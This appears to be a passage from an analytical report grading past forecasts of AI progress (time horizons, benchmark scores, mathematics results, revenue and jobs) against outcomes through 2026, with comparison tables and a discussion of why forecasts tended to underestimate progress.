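These forecasters weren't pessimistic about all technology; they expected green hydrogen, for example, to become much cheaper than it did. Across all 38 questions, individuals' forecasts were no more accurate than assuming no change or extending the trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual ones, but still no better than extending the trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which simple rules tend to predict well, so the result is little evidence about AI benchmarks in particular.

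### Doubling times for the time horizon

In March 2025 METR published the best-known trend in AI forecasting. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The most recent models suggested a faster pace, with a doubling about every four months. The leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes in February 2025. Extending both trends from there gives these predictions for two later models:

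| Model | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.0 hours | 4.0 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.6 hours | 6.0 hours | about 12 hours |

The faster trend clearly gave the better forecast. Its prediction for Opus 4.6 falls within METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours, while the slower trend's prediction does not. METR had expanded its set of tasks between the two measurements, so the jump from 4.8 to 12 hours partly reflects that change.

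Some forecasters still expected growth at a rate between the two trends. In January 2026, Cotra predicted in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. An increase from 4.8 hours to 24 implies a doubling about every five months. According to the newsletter's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the forecast already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

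Experts were even more cautious about the 80% horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. A seven-month doubling time gives almost exactly those figures, while a four-month one gives about 6.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That increase was most of what the median expert had predicted for the rest of the year.

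### What an analyst could have known about the change of pace

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows a similar change. Epoch AI found in late 2025 that the best score was rising nearly twice as fast as it had before 2024. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Bogaart and colleagues link the faster rise to reasoning models, which developers introduced in late 2024.

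An analyst could hardly have measured this change as it began. Suppose the best score had been rising by 8 points a year, then sped up to 14 in September 2024. By the end of that year, the new trend would have been only 2 points above the old one. Epoch AI's refits can move a model's score by that much, and only a few models set records in any four months. After a full year, the gap would have been 6 points, which is large enough to notice but too small to estimate the new slope precisely.

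OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 was an earlier reason to expect faster progress, but it didn't show how much faster, or for how long. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the new pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

That was a reasonable compromise, but the two trends soon led to very different predictions. From 50 minutes in February 2025, the 50% time horizon would reach about 7 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubled every seven months, and about 38 hours if it doubled every four. The halfway point, counted in doublings, is 17 hours. A forecaster who didn't know which trend would hold needed an interval that included both 7 and 38 hours.

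By January 2026, more than a year of data supported the faster trend. Cotra added a year's growth at that rate, 15.5 points, to the record of 154 held by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and predicted 169 for the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra had reached 169 by October, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. Cotra's forecast was at least five points too low, but extending the old pace of eight points a year would have been 12 points too low.

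Fable 5.2 is also above the trend for earlier reasoning models. Progress may have sped up again, perhaps because AI now contributes more to improving AI, but Bogaart and colleagues stress that this is one data point. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Two developers reaching the same level makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke, but doesn't establish that the trend has changed. A forecaster at the end of 2026 is in much the same position as Todd was in early 2025.

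### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The AI 2025 survey, run by AI Digest, collected forecasts from 421 people around the start of 2025. Most had entered the AI field recently, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so one might expect them to have overestimated progress.

According to Epoch AI, the respondents' median forecasts for benchmarks were fairly accurate. The starting scores in the table include o3, which OpenAI announced while people were still submitting forecasts.

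| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the forecasts missed by an average of 10 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 30. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, Pimpale and colleagues' fitted curves gave nearly the same forecasts as the crowd, with errors in the same directions. The errors on those two benchmarks therefore seem to have come more from the benchmarks and models than from people's judgement.

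The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. People who answered before o3, when the best score was only 2%, gave a median about 30% below the eventual result. Those who answered after o3 gave a median about 10% too high. Combining the two groups produced a forecast closer to the result than either group's median.

OSWorld scores are harder to interpret because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and about 10% of them depend on live web pages. Some of the rise from 24.5% to 72.6% may therefore come from changes in the test.

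Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the result, with a range from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. This close match is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because everyone was forecasting the same five results. A different result on one benchmark could have made most of its intervals wrong at once.

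Forecasts of the wider effects of AI were worse. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the 80% intervals contained that figure. The survey had given an out-of-date starting figure, but correcting it wouldn't have closed the gap, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple and it grew about 4.8 times. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

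The median respondent also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models on hacking, 65% on model autonomy, and 30% on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts had an average squared error of 0.26, where lower is better, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. The respondents forecast benchmark scores well, but not these judgements about what the models could help people do.

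A forecaster can be too fast on some measures and too slow on others, as Cotra was. She came third in the survey, although she overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimated revenue, which she expected to be only about $17 billion.

### The expert panel and FrontierMath

The forecasts that look worst today concern FrontierMath. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who answer questions about AI every month alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In the summer of 2025, when the best score on the three original tiers of FrontierMath was 19%, the median expert expected 75% by 2030 and the median member of the public expected 50%.

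According to Todd, the best score rose from about 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, passing the experts' 2030 forecast about four years early. Todd was on the panel himself, so he is also scoring his own forecasts, which were 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030.

The panel had little recent progress to extrapolate from, because its starting score was about what Epoch AI had measured for o3, which OpenAI had announced the previous December. Even allowing for that, the median forecast implied slow progress. A rise from 19% to 75% by the end of 2030 is an increase of 2.5 in log-odds, or about 0.5 a year. The score actually rose to 94% in a little over a year, an increase of 4.2 in log-odds.

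Choosing a different scale would not have been enough to correct the forecast. At the end of 2025, a forecaster could have assumed that 2026 would bring the same progress as 2025, when the score rose from 24% to 40.7%. Measuring that progress in percentage points gives a forecast of 57%, and measuring it in log-odds gives 60%. Replacing the 24% with Epoch AI's lower measurement of o3, 18.7%, raises the log-odds forecast to 67%. All three forecasts are far below 94%.

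The composite index would have given a better forecast. Cotra's forecast of 169 on the index corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath, which she reduced to 80% because she expected progress to slow near the top. GPT-6 Astra's index score was close to her forecast when the FrontierMath record reached 94%. The index was probably more informative because it reflected progress on dozens of other tests, while FrontierMath's own history showed only a jump followed by a year of modest gains. This is only one case, though, and the 85% implied by the index was still too low.

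Another clue was how many problems models could sometimes solve. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported that, when GPT-5 was new, at least one of many runs across models had solved 165 of 290 problems, or 57%. Epoch AI estimated that with more attempts this share would probably level off below 70%. That estimate applied to the models of the time, and a forecaster who treated it as a limit for 2026 would have been badly wrong.

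Epoch AI added a harder fourth tier to FrontierMath in the summer of 2025, and the best score that July was about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. This took only 14 months, so a forecaster who waited for a clear trend in the tier's scores would have had very little time to use it.

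### Hard programming problems

AI models reached the scores in LEAP's programming forecasts even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025 about AI performance on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

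The error is less precise than the percentages suggest. As a reader of the post pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, and each of the four leading models had solved one. The experts' forecast of 14% meant solving about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, its score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 12% and 62%. The four earlier models had also solved three different problems between them, or 20% of the set.

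Todd gives a higher result, 53% by the end of 2025. The two figures may refer to different sets of problems, since the benchmark changes over time, but both are well above what the median expert expected for 2026. Todd's forecast for that year was 23%.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

A survey in December 2024 asked over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve an open mathematics problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems chosen in 2000, and people had solved only one by 2025.

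The LEAP panel was more optimistic in 2025. Its median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Todd gave 7% for the end of 2027.

According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of another of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. The researchers' median forecast was therefore about 28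 years too late.

An event with a forecast probability of 10% should happen one time in ten, so this result alone doesn't prove that LEAP's experts were badly calibrated. But the same experts also underestimated scores on FrontierMath, and the two errors probably have a common cause. Todd says he expected a wider gap between problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and new mathematics. If that gap was small, anyone who underestimated the benchmark scores would also have underestimated what AI could do in research.

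Some forecasts were too early. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast by Aidan McLau that gave a 60% chance to one of OpenAI's o-series models solving a Millennium problem in 2025, but none did. McLau's date was still much closer to the truth than 2054, although the sceptics would score better if forecasts were judged only on whether the event happened by the end of 2025.

### AI 2027 and the leaders of AI companies

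*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario of AI progress up to superintelligence, with figures that people could later check. In February 2026, AI Futures Project, which wrote it, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, progress that the scenario expects to take 12 months would take about 18.

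The grade depends on how one combines the predictions. Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, but counting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figures because seven of its 15 predictions were about computing power and would have dominated the result if each prediction counted equally.

Time horizons grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error, but at 1.04 times the pace of one central version of its model. The 0.66 figure seems the fairer grade for the forecast because readers saw that curve, while the 1.04 figure is more useful for deciding whether to trust the corrected model.

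Scores on SWE-bench Verified and the benefit of AI to AI research both rose more slowly than predicted, but OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while AI Futures Project thought the real gap between the top American companies was zero to two months.

Progress in 2026 brought events closer to the scenario. Todd, relying on a later update by the same group, puts the pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's and counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. In September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's leading company. The scenario described the course of events its writers thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so they should have expected a pace below 100% on average.

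Todd also judges that AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only a little. He suggests that people would have done well to assume that whatever a leader promised in six months would take six to 18 months. That range is wide enough to include both a forecast that was exactly right and one that was off by a factor of three.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasts about jobs and general ability have failed more often than forecasts about tests. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted only one, the Olympiad gold medal, as a success. The four misses were predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

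A record of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and people seldom become famous for moderate ones. But the pattern fits the METR trial and the tests of office work, in which good benchmark scores went with much less practical success.

Forecasts of modest economic effects have done better so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or output by 2026, and Todd finds none. The median LEAP expert expects white-collar employment to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Both forecasts run until 2030, so it is too early to grade them.

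Even here, the errors went in both directions. Most LEAP forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of their working hours by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Companies were buying and using AI faster than forecasters expected, while its effects on total employment and output remained small.

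Older forecasts were similarly split between underestimates and overestimates. In a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. They overestimated growth in computing power and in measures of published research, and to a lesser extent in economic indicators.

### The cases side by side

The table lists the main forecasts in the order they were made. For the AI 2025 survey, the interval column shows how many of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the result.

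| Forecast | Made | Due | Predicted | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, MATH | Aug–Sept 2021 | June 2022 | 12.7% | Result far in the tail | 50.3% |
| Hypermind, MMLU | Aug–Sept 2021 | June 2022 | 57.1% | Result far in the tail | 68% |
| Steinhardt, MATH | July 2022 | June 2023 | Slightly above the result | Result at 41st percentile | 69.6% |
| AI researchers, Millennium-type problem | Dec 2024 | No fixed date | About 2054 | – | 2026 |
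| AI 2025 survey, SWE-bench Verified | Winter 2024–25 | Dec 2025 | 88% | 87% contained it | 80.9% |
| AI 2025 survey, Cybench | Winter 2024–25 | Dec 2025 | 62% | 70% contained it | 82% |
| AI 2025 survey, revenue | Winter 2024–25 | Dec 2025 | $16bn | 58% contained it | $30.4bn |
| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified | April 2025 | Mid-2025 | 85% | – | 74.5% |
| LEAP experts, FrontierMath | Summer 2025 | 2030 | 75% | A quarter said 60% or less | 94% by Sept 2026 |
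| LEAP experts, LiveCodeBench Pro | Nov–Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | 14% | – | At least 33% |
| Cotra, Epoch Capabilities Index | Jan 2026 | Dec 2026 | 169 | – | 174 by Nov 2026 |
| LEAP experts, 80% time horizon | Apr–May 2026 | Dec 2026 | 3.4 hours | – | 3.1 hours by May |

Forecasts with long horizons look worse than those for a year or less, partly because people check some of them before their target dates. By 2026, a score may already have passed the level forecast for 2030, which shows that the forecast was too slow. Nobody can show that a forecast was too fast until 2030, because the score could still rise to the predicted level. Any review of unfinished forecasts will therefore overstate the share that were too slow. This bias affects Todd's comparison and four of the rows above.

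Forecasts whose dates have arrived still tend to underestimate progress, but less than the unfinished forecasts suggest. In the AI 2025 survey, the median forecast was too high for one benchmark, clearly too low for two and almost right for the other two. *AI 2027* forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified. The first-year forecasts for MATH and MMLU were much too low.

Forecasts also seem to be more accurate for a combination of tests than for a single test. The index rose by 20 points in the year after Cotra's starting record, and a simple extension of its trend missed by about five. Forecasts of single tests had larger errors in both directions. One reason is that a new model may suddenly do much better on one kind of problem, as Minerva did on competition mathematics, while the average over many tests moves less. Nobody seems to have registered enough forecasts of the index to check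 this properly.

Several people made forecasting errors that a better scale would have reduced. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, those rises are 0.7 and 0.8, while a rise from 10% to 12% is 0.2. By the end of 2025 he had corrected this and begun to rely on the faster trend, and he considers his later forecasts more accurate. But changing the scale helped far too little on FrontierMath in 2026.

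New training methods explain some of the misses. Minerva's gain on MATH came after extra training on mathematical text, and the later change in trend came after reasoning models arrived. Once forecasters had seen reasoning models, their forecasts for the end of 2025 were fairly good. This explanation fits the progress of 2026 less well, because no single new method stands out as o1 did. Todd attributes progress to methods already in use in early 2025, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software around the models.

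These comparisons rest on few separate events. Three of the clearest misses, on FrontierMath, the Olympiad and the Millennium problems, all depended on how quickly reasoning models would improve at mathematics. Many of the forecasters also appear more than once (Cotra took part in the AI 2025 survey, and Todd was on the LEAP panel), and they could read one another's work.

Suppose Minerva in 2022, the faster pace after 2024 and the mathematical results of 2026 were three independent surprises. In all three, progress was faster than forecasters expected. If surprises were equally likely to go either way, all three would still go the same way a quarter of the time. The record is therefore a good reason to widen a forecast's interval upwards, but not a reliable basis for deciding how many points to add to the next forecast.
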